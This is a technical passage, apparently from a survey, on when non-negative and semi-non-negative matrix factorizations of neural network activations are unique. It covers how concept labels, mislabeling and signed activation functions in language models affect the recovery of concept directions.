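Rules of this kind have given good results on text. *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos, 2016) applies a related rule to a table of how often pairs of words occur together. The rule minimises the determinant of the table of correlations between topics and does not need words that belong to only one topic. Fu and colleagues compared it with latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model without a known guarantee of uniqueness, on 1,683 news articles with five topics. The determinant rule gave a separate list of words for each of five stories, including a strike at General Motors and a space shuttle mission. Latent Dirichlet allocation spread words about the 1998 White House scandal across several topics.

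The evidence for all three conditions in these papers comes from text, satellite images and synthetic tables. None of the papers tests the conditions on a neural network's activations.

### More directions than units

The uniqueness results above assume that the concept directions are linearly independent, so there can't be more factors than units. SAEs usually have more, so these results do not cover them. Arora and colleagues show what can go wrong when directions depend on one another. Some sample then has two descriptions that share no concept at all. Four of the directions in Vavasis's example illustrate this:

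(0, 0, 1, 1) + (1, 1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1) = (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1)

Even with all four directions known, a sample (1, 1, 1, 1) could contain the first pair of concepts or the second. Both descriptions are non-negative and use two active features, so neither non-negativity nor a preference for fewer active features rules one out.

### Why the best factorization is hard to find

Whether a table has a unique factorization is a separate question from whether an algorithm can find a factorization quickly. Vavasis's four-sample example connects the two questions, because he used the choice between its two solutions to show that exact NMF is hard to compute. His proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of clauses, each involving three variables. Vavasis built a larger factorization problem in which each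 variable has a copy of the four-point arrangement, with one triangle standing for "true" and the other for "false". An exact factorization exists only if the variables can be set to satisfy every clause at once. Exact NMF is therefore NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved it in polynomial time (time growing as a power of the table's size) could be used to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP in polynomial time.

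The number of factors in this construction grows with the number of variables and clauses. For a fixed number of factors k, Arora and colleagues found an algorithm for exact NMF whose running time is a power of the table's size. But the exponent grows steeply with k. Even after a later improvement it grows as k², so with ten factors it would be around 100.

Factorization is harder still when it can only approximate the data. A non-negative table of rank two always has an exact factorization with two factors, and it is easy to compute. But in October, Vandaele (2026) proved in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that finding the two factors with the smallest squared error is strongly NP-hard, meaning it remains hard even when the entries are whole numbers of moderate size. The proof turns a network of points into a table with one row and one column per point, plus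 an extra row and column that contain large numbers. One of the two factors has to fit those large numbers. How much the other factor can reduce the error depends on the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, and finding that group is a known NP-hard problem. Matthew Colbrook had already posted an AI-generated proof on 11 September that this factorization problem is NP-hard.

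Another limit on NMF, on the speed of exact algorithms, is no longer supported. Arora and colleagues proved that an exact algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than k would also solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. This seemed to rule out such an algorithm, because most researchers accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI announced a refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic then released its own. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that there was a simpler one by late November. Arora and colleagues' proof is still correct, but it no longer gives a reason to think that a faster exact algorithm is impossible.

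This does not mean that a faster algorithm for NMF exists. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the consequences of the hypothesis may be true even though the hypothesis is false, and that the new algorithm does not give subexponential algorithms for all of NP. The NP-hardness results still hold because they never relied on the hypothesis. The refutation also has no practical effect on factorizing activations. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

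These hardness results all concern worst-case tables. Separable tables are easy to factor, and Arora and colleagues cite overwhelming evidence that ordinary heuristics find good enough factorizations in practice. However, the heuristics give no indication of whether a factorization is the best one.

### Why the starting point matters

NMF algorithms usually start from random numbers and improve B and A in turn. Vandaele notes that they are guaranteed, at best, to approach a point where no small change reduces the error. There may be several such points, and the starting values determine which one the algorithm approaches. The starting values also matter in algorithms that multiply the current entries at each step, as the coefficient step of semi-NMF does, because an entry that starts at zero stays at zero.

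Different runs can also disagree because they stop too soon. Suppose the pure snout in the fifth dog region is very faint, so that its column is (0, 0.1, 0.3). The exact factorization is still unique, with the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). But a run that has reached (2, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 3) reproduces the first four regions perfectly and misses only part of the fifth. Its squared error is about 0.03, or 0.02% of the table's sum of squares. Many stopping rules would accept that error, and a little noise in the other regions could make the wrong directions fit better than the right ones.

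Lu, Monsoor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, using photographs of faces, recordings of spoken digits, counts of verbs in text, and synthetic tables. They compared their own algorithm with nine others, each run from nine starting points. Most of the algorithms reached about the same error when run long enough, often for days. Only four of more than 400 comparisons ended in minima that were really different.

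This is more encouraging than the SAE results in the first section, but it does not show that the factors were identifiable. Lu and colleagues count two solutions as equivalent if a rotation turns one into the other, and a rotation can mix several concept directions. Such rotations appeared in their synthetic tables. Some of these tables came from factors without any zeros, for which plain NMF cannot be unique. They also kept only the best of the nine runs for each algorithm, so the comparison does not show how reliable a single run is.

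On the real data, the other algorithm's factors matched those of the new algorithm, up to order and scale, only when both had reached the same minimum. Even a slightly higher error greatly reduced the number of matches. An analyst who finds different factors in two runs should therefore compare the runs' errors first. If one run's error is clearly higher, that run stopped early or ended in a worse minimum, and more computation may help. If both runs converged to the same error, more than one factorization probably fits the data equally well, and further runs will not settle which is right.

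## What correct labels add, and what wrong labels do

Plain NMF can be unique only if the coefficients contain enough zeros, and the algorithm has to locate them. Support constraints use the labels to set some of these zeros in advance. Which concept directions these zeros determine depends mainly on which concepts occur together.

### The intersection condition

Each sample has a label pattern, the set of concepts that the labels allow in it. In a sample with the pattern {1, 2}, only concepts 1 and 2 may have non-zero coefficients. Suppose for now that the labels are correct and that X = BA holds exactly. Suppose also that no concept direction is a linear combination of the others, and that the samples with each label pattern span the space of its concept directions. For a pattern of two concepts, this requires at least two samples that mix them in different proportions.

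Under these assumptions, the data determine direction k up to scale exactly when the label patterns that contain k have only k in common. If concept 1 occurs in the patterns {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the data determine its direction. If it occurs only in {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, the data do not determine its direction, because both patterns also contain concept 2.

The proof is geometric. Every sample with the pattern {1, 2} is a mixture of b₁ and b₂, so it lies in the plane through those two directions. These samples vary enough to span the plane, so an analyst can compute the plane from them without knowing either direction. The samples with the pattern {1, 3} give a second plane, through b₁ and b₃. Because the three directions are linearly independent, the two planes meet only in the line through b₁. Any other factorization consistent with the same labels must produce the same two planes, so its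 first direction lies on the same line.

Larger patterns work the same way but give spaces with more dimensions. Two such spaces overlap only in the directions their patterns share. The spaces of all the patterns that contain k intersect in the span of the concepts common to those patterns, which is a line only if k is the only common concept.

For the other half of the claim, suppose that some concept m is in every pattern that contains k. Then for any number t,

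bₖaₖ + bₘaₘ = (bₖ + t bₘ)aₖ + bₘ(aₘ − t aₖ)

where aₖ and aₘ are the two coefficients in a given sample. The right-hand side uses a different direction for k but gives the same activations. It changes the coefficient of m only in samples that contain k, and the labels allow m in all of these, so they cannot exclude the rival.

This argument does not require non-negative numbers. If the condition holds, only the length and sign of each direction are undetermined, since (−bₖ)(−aₖ) = bₖaₖ. Requiring non-negative coefficients fixes the sign. The result therefore covers semi-NMF as well as plain NMF.

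Correct labels can determine the concept directions without the pure samples that separability requires. The previous section's six samples each mix two concepts in the proportions 2:1 or 1:2. Without labels, an upside-down triangle fits around them as well as the true triangle does. With the label patterns {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the same samples determine all three directions. The labels rule out the upside-down triangle because it treats (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) as mixtures of the same two concepts, while their labels are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

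### Test items in place of samples

The condition comes from research on psychological and educational tests. Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data*, studied tables of people's answers to test items. The designer of a mathematics test knows that one item requires algebra, another calculus and a third both, but has no direct measure of anyone's ability in either. Their model has the same form as a factorization of activations:

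| In a test | In a network |
|---|---|
| Person | Unit |
| Test item | Sample |
| The abilities that an item requires | Label pattern |
| Everyone's scores on one ability | Concept direction |
| How strongly an item depends on each ability | Coefficients |

Their first theorem shows that the intersection condition is necessary and sufficient for identifying a factor. It allows for noise and covers yes-or-no answers, counts and continuous data. To handle noise, the theorem applies as the numbers of people and items both grow without limit, and it includes only patterns that keep a fixed share of the items. A network layer has a fixed number of units, so the theorem holds only approximately for noisy activations. The geometric argument above works for a table of any size but needs an exact fit.

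Chen and colleagues show that test items measuring one ability each, which test designers have traditionally preferred, are safe but unnecessary. In one simulation, every item depended on three adjacent factors out of five arranged in a circle. The estimated factors still approached the true ones as the tables grew.

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) applies the same condition to the observed variables, which correspond to units. For each factor, some set of variables must have only that factor in common. This condition, together with a preference for sparse connections, identifies independent factors even when the data are a nonlinear function of them.

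### A concept that never occurs without another

A small example shows how much freedom remains when the condition fails. Let the true directions be b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1). Concept 1 occurs in two samples, with coefficients (1, 2) and (2, 3), so concept 2 is present both times. A third sample, (0, 1), contains only concept 2 and determines its direction. Replacing b₁ with b₁ + t b₂ gives the following alternatives:

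| t | Direction for concept 1 | Coefficients of concept 2 in the first two samples | Semi-NMF | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, −1) | 3 and 5 | allowed | excluded |
| 0 (true) | (1, 0) | 2 and 3 | allowed | allowed |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | allowed | allowed |
| 1.5 | (1, 1.5) | 0.5 and 0 | allowed | allowed |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 0 and −1 | excluded | excluded |

NMF allows t from 0 to 1.5, and semi-NMF also allows any negative t. The upper limit is again the smallest ratio of concept 2 to concept 1. At that limit, the direction named after concept 1 contains more of concept 2 than of concept 1 and lies 56 degrees from the true direction. With a large negative t, this direction can point almost directly away from concept 2.

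In these alternatives, the direction of concept 1 and the coefficients of concept 2 are wrong, but the coefficients of concept 1 and the direction of concept 2 are correct for every t. An analyst who only wants to measure how much of concept 1 a sample contains would get the right answer. But one who adds the direction for concept 1 to a network's activations, to see how its behaviour changes, would also add or remove some of concept 2.

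A close fit does not show that the factors are correct. Chen and colleagues simulated tables with two factors, where half of the items depended on the first factor alone and half on both, so the second never occurred without the first. As the tables grew to 1,000 items, the error of the fit and the error in the first factor both fell toward zero, but the estimated second factor remained more than 17 degrees from the true one in most of the tables.

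An analyst can check for this problem before fitting anything by counting, for each ordered pair of concepts, the samples whose labels allow the first and rule out the second. A zero count means there is a direction that the labels cannot determine. For 30 concepts, there are 870 counts.

### When the exceptions are rare

If concept 1 almost always occurs with concept 2, only the few samples where it occurs without concept 2 can distinguish the two directions, and there may be too few of them. This happened with hypertension and renal failure in the hospital records. Collecting more samples that contain both concepts does not help.

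Chen and colleagues quantify this with an error bound for finite tables. For each label pattern, they compute the smallest singular value of its samples' coefficients, which measures how much the samples vary in the direction in which they vary least. They divide this value by the square root of the total number of samples to get the pattern's strength. Determining direction k requires a collection of patterns that have only k in common, and the collection is as strong as its weakest pattern. The bound uses the strongest such collection, unless the concept directions are so nearly dependent that they are the tighter limit.

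If only ten of 10,000 samples contain concept 1 alone, each with a coefficient of 1, the strength is √10/√10,000, or about 0.03. With 1,000 such samples, it would be about 0.32. The bound guarantees less accuracy as the strength falls, and below a certain threshold it guarantees nothing.

The bound also shrinks with the square root of the number of units or the number of samples, whichever is smaller. A layer usually has fewer units than there are samples, so extra samples would eventually stop improving the bound. This limit is probably too pessimistic for activations. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in a linear model with far more samples than units, the error can keep shrinking with the square root of the number of samples.

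Nearly parallel directions are also harder to separate. With noisy data, the computed planes are slightly wrong, and so is the line where they cross. Chen and colleagues prove that the error in the intersection is at most a multiple of the errors in the two spaces. The multiple depends on the smallest non-zero angle between the spaces. It is 16 at 90 degrees, 192 at 60 degrees and more than 12,000 at 30 degrees. These are worst-case figures, but they suggest that labels will separate "dog" from "car" more reliably than "dog" from "wolf" if the network represents dogs and wolves by similar directions.

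Noise also makes the factorization harder to compute. If the data are exact and the labels meet the condition, the analyst can find the directions by intersecting the spaces, using ordinary linear algebra. Otherwise, when the data are noisy, the analyst has to search for the best fit. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021), in *Spurious Valleys, NP-hardness, and Tractability of Sparse Matrix Factorization With Fixed Support*, prove that this is NP-hard in general, even when the positions of the zeros are known.

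The hard cases that Le and colleagues study differ from labelled activations in two ways. They restrict the entries of both factor matrices, whereas labels restrict only the coefficients, and their number of factors is one more than the length of the table's shorter side. The proof also concerns solutions of extremely high accuracy, and the paper leaves open whether the less precise solutions that machine learning usually needs are easy to find. It also describes some arrangements of zeros for which a fast algorithm finds the best fit.

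### How a wrong label tilts a direction

A false "absent" label does more harm than a false "present" label because it excludes the true factorization, and other directions have to compensate for the missing concept. How much those directions change depends on how many samples have the false label.

Suppose two concepts have true directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Of 300 samples, 100 contain only concept 1, 100 contain only concept 2, and 100 contain both, and each concept present has coefficient 1. If 20 of the mixed samples are wrongly labelled as lacking concept 1, the factorization has to represent these samples, which are really (1, 1), as multiples of its direction for concept 2. It must use that same direction for the 100 samples at (0, 1).

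Least squares settles on a compromise. The best single direction for a group of samples is the leading eigenvector of the sum of xxᵀ over the group, which here is

100 × (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ + 20 × (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ

This matrix has rows (20, 20) and (20, 120), and its leading eigenvector is proportional to (0.19, 1), so the direction for concept 2 has tilted about 11 degrees toward concept 1. The tilt lowers the squared error from 20 to about 16, so a better optimiser would not remove it. It also distorts samples with correct labels. In the 80 mixed samples whose labels still allow both concepts, the coefficient of concept 1 falls from 1 to 0.81, because the direction for concept 2 now supplies part of concept 1.

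For n correctly labelled samples of concept 2 alone and m mixed samples with the false label, the angle of the tilt φ satisfies

tan 2φ = 2m/n

The effect of wrong labels depends on the ratio of wrong to correct samples within the affected pattern, which can be high even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose that concept 1 occurs in 1,000 samples, of which 990 also contain concept 2. If the labels miss concept 2 in 1% of those 990, they group about ten samples that contain both concepts with the ten that contain only concept 1. Half of the samples that separate the two concepts are then mislabeled, and the direction for concept 1 tilts by about 32 degrees.

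In the example with 300 samples, each mislabelled sample has a squared error of about 0.63, compared with 0.04 for a correctly labelled sample of concept 2, so an analyst could look for wrong labels by rechecking the samples with the worst fit. This fails when there are as many wrong labels as correct ones, because the correctly labelled samples then have the larger squared error, about 0.28 compared with 0.11 for the mislabelled samples.

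False "present" labels do harm only when they are so common that the intersection condition fails. If 20 of the hundred samples of concept 2 are wrongly labeled as also having concept 1, both directions stay exact, and the coefficient of concept 1 in those 20 samples is zero. If all hundred are mislabeled this way, no sample is labeled as having concept 2 without concept 1, and semi-NMF can replace (0, 1) with (−1, 1) without fitting the data any worse. Plain NMF still gives the right answer, because (−1, 1) has a negative entry and tilting (0, 1) the other way would require negative coefficients.

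It is therefore better to rule out a concept only when its absence is nearly certain, and to allow it otherwise. In principle, a few absences are enough to determine each concept's coefficients up to scale. When the true directions are linearly independent, another factorization's coefficients for concept m must be a weighted sum of the true coefficients of all the concepts, and must be zero in every sample marked as lacking m. If those samples together span the other concepts, the weights on the other concepts must be zero, so the coefficients for m are a multiple of the true ones. For 30 concepts, this takes 29 suitably varied samples per concept, or 870 correct absences in total, and the labels could allow every concept in all other cases. Noisy activations would require many more absences.

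### Labels that record only presence

Many easily obtained labels are reliable only when they are present. Joshi and colleagues give the example of insulin in a patient's record, which strongly indicates diabetes. Its absence is only weak evidence against diabetes, since many people with diabetes don't take insulin. Similarly, a caption that mentions a dog suggests that the photograph shows one, but many photographs of dogs have captions that mention something else.

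Such labels cannot serve directly as support constraints because they provide no reliable zeros, and treating every missing label as an absence would create many false zeros. Requiring a positive coefficient wherever the label appears does not help much either, because under semi-NMF an analyst can subtract any amount of bₘ from bₖ and increase the coefficients of m to compensate, while every positive coefficient stays positive. Labels of presence can therefore match factors to names, but they cannot determine the factors' directions.

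Halpern and colleagues take a different approach in anchored discrete factor analysis. They treat each label as a noisy measurement with known error rates, and correct the statistics instead of the individual labels. If a concept occurs in a share p of the samples, and its label appears in a share r₁ of the samples with the concept and r₀ of those without it, then

P(label) = r₁p + r₀(1 − p), so p = (P(label) − r₀)/(r₁ − r₀)

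The calculation works whenever r₁ and r₀ differ. For a label that records only presence, r₀ is zero.

The same idea gives the rate at which concepts occur together. Suppose that one label appears in 40% of the patients with its condition, a second in 50%, and neither appears without its condition. The first label appears in 12% of all patients, the second in 20%, and both in 4%. Dividing by the detection rates shows that 30% of patients have the first condition, 40% have the second and 4%/(0.4 × 0.5) = 20% have both. So two thirds of the patients with the first condition also have the second, whereas the raw labels would give one third. The method treats every other word in the record as a measurement without error and uses the same calculation to find how often it occurs with each condition.

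Halpern and colleagues list four ways to find the error rates:

- With two labels for the same concept, plus any third variable related to both, the joint frequencies of the three reveal the error rates of the two labels.
- For labels that record only presence, a classifier can learn to predict which samples have the label. Its predictions for samples that clearly contain the concept then estimate the detection rate.
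- Other estimators work if the data include at least one unambiguous case with the concept and one without it.
- An expert can check a small number of samples. In the emergency department, a physician answered a few questions about each patient during normal work.

However, Halpern and colleagues gave every method the true error rates in their experiments. Their results show that the correction works when the rates are known, but not how well it works with estimated rates.

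The correction could also apply to activations if each concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength. If the labels for the 300 samples miss concept 1 in ten of the samples that contain it alone and ten of the mixed ones, using the labels as coefficients gives (0.06, 1) for the second direction. Least squares uses only sums over the samples, and dividing every sum that involves the label for concept 1 by that label's detection rate, 0.9, recovers (0, 1) exactly.

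The correction relies on the errors for one concept being unrelated to the other concepts in the sample. In the original version of the example, all 20 errors fall on mixed samples. The overall detection rate is still 0.9, but the correction reduces the tilt only from about 7 degrees to 4. A captioner who leaves out the grass whenever there is also a dog would produce errors of this kind.

Real anchors also break the assumption that each depends on a single concept. As a result, the corrected statistics can contradict each other. For example, the estimate for concepts 1 and 2 may imply a different frequency for concept 1 than the estimate for concepts 1 and 3 does. Halpern and colleagues found that forcing the estimates to be consistent gave a better model of how programming topics occur together. The improvement disappeared on artificial data with perfect anchors, which suggests that the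 constraints were compensating for flaws in the real anchors. The constraints did not significantly improve the prediction of a question's missing topic. With 50 topics, the strictest version took 6,073 seconds, compared with 30 for the simplest.

### More concepts than units

The argument so far assumes independent directions, as do the uniqueness results for plain NMF, so it allows no more concepts than units. With more concepts than units, two label patterns that share no concepts can still have overlapping spaces. In Vavasis's example, the plane through (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0) crosses the plane through (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) along (1, 1, 1, 1), which is not the direction of any concept.

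The proof only needs the directions in any two label patterns, taken together, to be independent; the full set can be dependent. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives an example with six directions in five dimensions: the five unit axes and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1), which is the sum of the first, third and fifth. The concepts occur in neighbouring pairs around a circle: {1, 2}, {2, 3} and so on to {6, 1}. No two pairs together contain all four of the dependent directions, so the planes they span share a line only when the pairs share a concept, and the data determine all six directions.

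The concept directions do not always determine the coefficients of a new sample. Without a label, the activation (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) could contain concept 6 alone or concepts 1, 3 and 5 together. A label that rules out concept 6 shows that the activation contains concepts 1, 3 and 5.

Garfinkle and Hillar do not assume that anyone knows the patterns. Their guarantee requires only that each sample contains few concepts, and it holds up to an error proportional to the noise. But it needs an enormous amount of data. For m directions and k concepts per sample, their formula for the number of samples is

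m(k − 1)C(m, k) + m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k concepts out of m. The example with six directions needs 96 samples. With correct labels and no noise, two samples per pair are enough, which makes 12. For 64 directions and eight concepts per sample, the formula gives about two trillion, while correct labels for 64 overlapping patterns would reduce the number to 512. The formula gives a sufficient number, and real data may need far fewer, but the comparison shows how much of the work consists of finding out which concepts are present.

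Another way to handle many concepts is to look at a few at a time. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) subtract the activations of one text from those of another, so anything the two texts share cancels. Their example compares "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", where the shape and the object stay the same and only three concepts change. The layer then needs at least as many units as there are concepts that change in any of the pairs, regardless of how many other concepts it represents.

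They use a different form of the intersection condition. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same must together include changes in all the others. This condition can hold even if all but one of the concepts change in every pair. The changes don't need labels, because the method looks for the solution with the fewest changes per pair. However, the proof assumes that the analyst knows the average number of changes and uses as many factors as there are changing concepts. Using differences also means giving up non-negativity, because a concept can decrease as well as increase from one text to the next. The sign of each direction is therefore undetermined.

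### Concepts without labels

No list of labels covers everything a layer represents. Giving a concept no factor has the same effect as labelling it absent from every sample. If an unlabelled concept appears in 20 of the 120 samples reserved for concept 2, the direction for concept 2 tilts by the same 11 degrees as before.

Adding spare factors, the obvious remedy, makes the intersection condition fail for every named concept. A spare factor has no name and may appear in any sample, so it belongs to every label pattern. The patterns that contain a named concept k therefore share at least two members, k and the spare factor. As a result, each named direction is determined only up to adding or subtracting some of the spare direction.

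Chen and colleagues face the same difficulty when they add an intercept to their model. The intercept is a term that affects all people equally and can differ from item to item. In a network, it would be a direction that raises every unit by the same amount. They make the solution unique again by requiring the entries of every other direction to average zero. This works because the analyst knows the extra direction in advance, but would not know the direction of an unlabelled concept.

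The bias vector in the hospital model avoids the ambiguity because it is the same for every patient, so it cannot change to compensate for a change in a named direction. For the same reason, it cannot account for the illness that brought a patient to hospital, which the labels leave out. Joshi and colleagues suggest adding another term for this illness, but the ambiguity returns if that term's coefficients can vary freely.

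Non-negativity can determine more than a sign here. Plain NMF rules out adding any of the spare direction to a named one if some sample contains the named concept without the unlabelled one. It also rules out subtracting any if the spare direction raises a unit that the named direction leaves at zero. Semi-NMF rules out only the addition. But subtracting always increases the spare coefficients, so the analyst can fix the length of the spare direction and choose, among equally good fits, the one with the smallest total of spare coefficients. This picks out the true named direction, again if the unlabelled concept is sometimes absent when the named one is present.

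When there are several spare factors, the labels cannot be used to distinguish them. At best, the data determine the space these factors span, so it would be a mistake to name each one afterwards as if it stood for a concept.

The number of spare factors is also a guess. Too few let unlabelled concepts mix into the named directions, while too many make the solution less certain. Garfinkle and Hillar quantify this loss of certainty for factorizations without labels. If each concept occurs in r patterns, each surplus factor removes up to r − 1 directions from the guarantee. In their example with six directions, r is 2, so with one surplus factor the guarantee still covers at least five of them.

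In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with no anchored features on artificial activations generated from known directions. Its error was close to zero, yet none of the directions it learned matched a true one. Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties some of the SAE's features to directions known in advance and leaves the rest free. They report that this recovers substantially more of the true features. It requires more from the analyst than labels do, because the analyst has to supply the directions themselves.

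## Signed activations and what can stay non-negative

Plain NMF requires data with no negative entries. Whether a network's activations meet this requirement depends on the activation function and on where in the network the analyst records them. In most current language models, activations include both positive and negative values almost everywhere.

### Where negative values come from

A unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, called its pre-activation, and passes z through an activation function. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats three common activation functions as one family, in which z is multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1 that rises with z. In the rectifier, or ReLU, the gate is 0 for all negative z, so the output is never negative. GELU, introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), uses the gate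 Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. SiLU uses the gate 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The GELU and SiLU gates are always above 0, so every negative z gives a negative output.

The negative outputs of GELU and SiLU stay close to zero. GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 at z ≈ −0.75. For SiLU, *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a minimum of about −0.28 at z ≈ −1.28. As z decreases further, both functions rise back toward zero.

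Most current language models use a gated unit, whose output has no minimum. In SwiGLU, one version, each unit computes two weighted sums, z and u, and outputs SiLU(z) × u. Since u can be any number, so can the output. With z = 3 and u = −2, for example, it is about −5.7. *Prox* (2026) calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted gated unit and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) adds OLMo. Gemma and T5 v1.1 use GELU in the gate instead of SiLU, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

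| Recorded values | Formula | Lowest value | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(z, 0) | 0 | ResNet-50 |
| Squared ReLU | max(z, 0)² | 0 | Nemotron 3 |
| GELU | zΦ(z) | −0.17 | Pythia |
| SiLU (before the product) | z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.28 | Qwen3, Llama 3, Mistral |
| SwiGLU product | SiLU(z) × u | none | Qwen3, Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo |
| GeGLU product | GELU(z) × u | none | Gemma, T5 v1.1 |
| Embeddings and residual stream | sums of learned vectors | none | all of the language models above |

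The last row holds for any activation function. Each token enters the model as a learned vector called an embedding. Each layer then multiplies its output by weights of either sign and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. So the residual stream is signed even in a model whose activation functions are all rectifiers.

Nemotron 3 is the main exception among these language models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports squared ReLU in the model's expert layers, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model in the same family. Models with squared ReLU may stay rare. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters and recommends SwiGLU, which ran up to 5% slower but gave a lower training loss, by a margin that grew with scale to about 1%.

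### What the negative values carry

If the negative outputs were only a by-product of smooth functions, an analyst could delete them at little cost. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested what happens when the network itself has to do without some of them. They replaced negative pre-activations with zero in the gates of about 1% of the units in each layer, which is the same as clipping the SiLU output at zero. They chose the units whose pre-activations were least like a bell curve. One test then asked the model to choose between a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%:

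| Model | Unchanged | 1% of units, chosen | 1% of units, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.7% |

On a second, broader grammar test, the losses were only two to five points. Clipping random units had almost no effect, so the typical unit's negative values matter far less than those of the few selected units. Their effects still add up, though. Clipping the 40% of Llama's units whose values were most like a bell curve left its grammar intact but raised its error on eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge by about 11 points on average.

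One unit in the smaller model Pythia 1.4B shows how a negative value can be informative. It separates "for" from "the", although their inputs are similar. In eight of the ten word pairs that it separates most, both pre-activations are negative and differ only in how negative they are. GELU keeps part of that difference, because it maps a slightly negative input to a clearly negative output and a very negative input to almost zero. Clipping sets both outputs to exactly zero, so the difference is lost.

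Kong and colleagues also made the negative outputs of 2% of Llama's units positive, keeping their size. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 6.5 to 2,277. Removing the same units' positive outputs did less damage than flipping the sign of the negative ones, but more than removing the negative ones.

The residual stream gives stronger evidence that signs matter. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) replaced every entry of the final hidden state with +1 or −1 according to its sign. Across four language models, this preserved 56–94% of top-five accuracy, which is how often the next token is among the model's top five guesses. Shuffling the same signs among the units reduced this accuracy to 0%.

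They also used signs to detect concepts. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions or professions, they took 50 example tokens and kept the units whose sign best distinguished these from the rest of the vocabulary. A token's score is the share of those units that have the expected sign. For single tokens out of context, this score ranked tokens of the concept above others more than 99% of the time, although this test seems to include the example tokens used to choose the units. In running text the figure was 82–96%. Reversing the expected signs while the model ran made it less likely to produce the concept's words, while reversing the signs of random units did not.

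For a concept detected in this way, units below zero are as much a part of the pattern as units above zero. Clipping negative entries to zero would preserve some of the pattern, since the positive entries would still differ from the zeros. But a factorization builds each sample by adding directions together, and a direction without negative entries cannot lower any unit's activation.

### Clipping, shifting and splitting

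Three simple repairs make signed data non-negative before plain NMF begins. Barez and colleagues warn that preprocessing of this kind may distort the structure of the activations, and a very small example shows how. Let concept 1 have the direction (1, 0) and concept 2 the direction (−1, 1). A sample that contains one unit of each is (1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (0, 1). The repaired samples should add up in the same way:

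| | Concept 1 alone | Concept 2 alone | Both | Sum of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Clipped at zero | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Shifted by 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Split | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |

Clipping makes the sample with both concepts identical to the one with concept 2 alone, so no factorization of the clipped data can separate them. Correct labels do not help, because a label that allows concept 1 in the mixed sample also allows concept 1's coefficient to be zero, which gives the best fit after clipping.

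Adding a constant to every entry keeps all the information, but it adds the constant once per sample, however many concepts the sample contains. Two factors with directions (2, 1) and (0, 2) can still reproduce the shifted table, but they give the mixed sample half a unit of concept 1 and three quarters of a unit of concept 2. To get the amounts right, the factorization needs a third factor for the constant. The directions (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) work, with the constant's coefficients being 1, 0 and 0 across the three samples. The constant then appears only in the sample without concept 2, and the direction for concept 2 no longer shows that concept 2 lowers unit 1.

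A shift also removes the zeros that plain NMF depends on for uniqueness. Adding 0.28 makes the output of SiLU alone non-negative, but it also gives every inactive unit the value 0.28. For gated products and the residual stream, the shift has to match the size of the most negative entry in the data, so one extreme value can determine the shift for every entry. Using a separate shift for each unit limits this problem to the unit with the extreme value.

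Splitting replaces each unit with two, one for its positive part, max(x, 0), and one for the size of its negative part, max(−x, 0). The table lists the two positive parts first, then the two negative parts. An analyst can recover the original by subtraction, but splitting does not preserve sums. The split vectors of the two concepts add up to (1, 1, 1, 0), whereas the split vector of the mixed sample is (0, 1, 0, 0). In the original data, concept 1 raises unit 1 and concept 2 lowers it, so the two effects cancel. After the split, they cannot cancel because they are in different rows.

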